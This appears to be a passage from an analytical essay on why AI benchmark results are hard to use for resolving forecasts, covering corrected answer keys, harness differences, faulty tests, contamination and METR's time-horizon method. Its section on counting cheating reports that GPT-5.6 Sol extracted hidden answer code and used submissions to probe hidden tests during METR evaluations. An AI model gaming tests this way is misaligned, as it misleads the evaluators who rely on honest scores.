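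Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2026. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), came out on 12 June with 338 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the originals. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar.

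When a benchmark's answer key is corrected, a forecast of which model would lead should hold up better than a forecast of a score. If 30% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that solves 60% of all the problems scores 42% before the correction and 60% after it. A forecast of 50% would look too high on the old version and too low on the corrected one.

### Different software around the same model

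ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two harnesses, the software that presents a test to a model and returns its answers. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

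| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Changing the effort setting shifts the score by up to 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but by only about three with the Provider Adapter. An analyst therefore can't estimate separate corrections for harness and effort and add them together. Cost doesn't rise with effort here. The best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost nearly $50,000.

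OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and will now publish both results. Both harnesses are reasonable ways to test a model, but a forecast of 80% by the end of 2026 would be right under only one of them.

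Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### How to count cheating

METR (2026) had to decide how to score attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual software.

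The table shows the 50% time horizon under three ways of treating these attempts. The last column shows where each figure would fall in Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 if it were the year-end record, using the lognormal distribution fitted to that forecast earlier.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Quantile of Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10% |
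| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 97% |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 99.9% |

The forecast would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level under the first two treatments and fail it under the third. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

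METR judged, partly from the long-term trend, that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. Relying on the trend is sensible when assessing a model's risks. But an analyst who used the trend to choose between 11 and 270 hours could not then use the chosen figure to test the trend.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, which was used in several forecasts discussed earlier, has 500 software problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common fault was a test that required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

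That percentage applies only to problems o3 had struggled with, but it implies about 82 faulty problems in the whole set. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. To reach the 85% forecast in *AI 2027* or the 88% forecast in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, a system would have to pass some tests that the engineers thought nearly or completely impossible. The faulty problems may therefore explain part of what looked like slow progress in AI.

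Contamination, where a model has seen test problems or their solutions in training, has the opposite effect and raises scores. A model that has memorized the original solution can even pass a test that wrongly rejects every alternative. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* concludes that SWE-bench Verified has both faulty tests and contamination, and no longer usefully measures software development ability. OpenAI had encouraged people to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but then audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Moving a forecast to a successor benchmark may therefore only replace one set of faults with another.

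### Too few long tasks

A benchmark can also run out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the enlarged task set nearly saturated. The set has no task longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence of the task length at which the strongest systems' success rate falls. Estimates of their horizons therefore depend more on the shape of the fitted curve and on results from easy tasks.

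METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its performance was now strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Removing them made the curve steeper.

The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high as well. METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. With errors this large, the longest estimates will tend to be overestimates. One adjustment for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36%, though METR warns that the true effect is very uncertain.

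There were too few long tasks even before systems reached the ceiling. In 2025, the longest horizons were between about one and four hours, and critics objected that METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. If a system's true success rate on such tasks were 50%, the rate measured on 14 of them would have a standard error of 13 percentage points. The topics of the tasks were also public, and many involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas where AI companies were already working to improve their systems. Defenders of METR's chart reply that the exponential trend covers six years and also appears in other data sets. This is good evidence for the general trend, but it does little to show that any single horizon used to resolve a forecast is accurate.

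Repeated runs don't make up for a lack of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If the attempts were independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Later attempts at the same task therefore add less information than independent attempts would.

### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

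METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their model, the log-odds that system j solves task i are

αⱼ − βθᵢ

where αⱼ is the system's ability, θᵢ is the task's difficulty and β is a constant shared by all systems. Average difficulty depends on human time through a curve that can bend but never fall. Tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty, and related tasks tend to differ in the same direction.

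Under METR's assumption, this curve would be a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A system's horizon can cross that range with only a small gain in ability, so multiplying the horizon by a given factor does not always reflect the same gain.

The new model also predicted results on tasks held out from the fit better than a version of METR's method did, on all twelve combinations of score and weighting that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for those systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

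However, the systems' estimated abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly on the same logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line passes through the flat stretch instead of following it, so the published horizons track ability well even where they are poor estimates of human time. This suggests that the flat stretch explains less of the published trend's speed than it would if METR had used the new curve. The exponential growth itself isn't in dispute, but nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. Another flat or steep stretch there would change what a further doubling of the horizon means.

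### What forecasters and testers can do

Forecasters can name the benchmark version, software, computing budget and scoring rule, and save a copy of the analysis code. The forecast is then testable only while someone keeps running that version. Designers may retire it or find it full of errors, and the best systems may reach its ceiling. Forecasters therefore need a fallback, such as a named successor or a rule that voids the forecast. Costa would also have them state how they will link a new version to the old one.

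Benchmark designers can keep some of the same tasks across versions. METR reports keeping 155 of its original 170 tasks and changing 53 of those, which leaves 102 unchanged. Calculating horizons on those 102 alone would show how much of an apparent change in progress came from the revision. But old tasks are the most likely to have leaked into training data, and the strongest systems may already solve most of them.

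Testers can also rerun old systems, changing one thing at a time. When METR replaced its testing software, it ran five systems on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, three systems had nearly the same horizons with either software. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the change in its estimates. It couldn't rerun every system, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others needed substantial changes to the software.

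Where no single scoring is clearly right, the analyst can list the defensible ones before seeing the results, test the forecast under each, and reject it only if it fails under all of them. If the correct scoring is on the list, testing at the 5% level still rejects a correct forecast at most 5% of the time, however many scorings the analyst includes, because the forecast would have to fail under the correct scoring too. However, the test is less likely to reject a bad forecast, which needs to pass under only one lenient scoring. With GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours, almost any recent forecast would pass.
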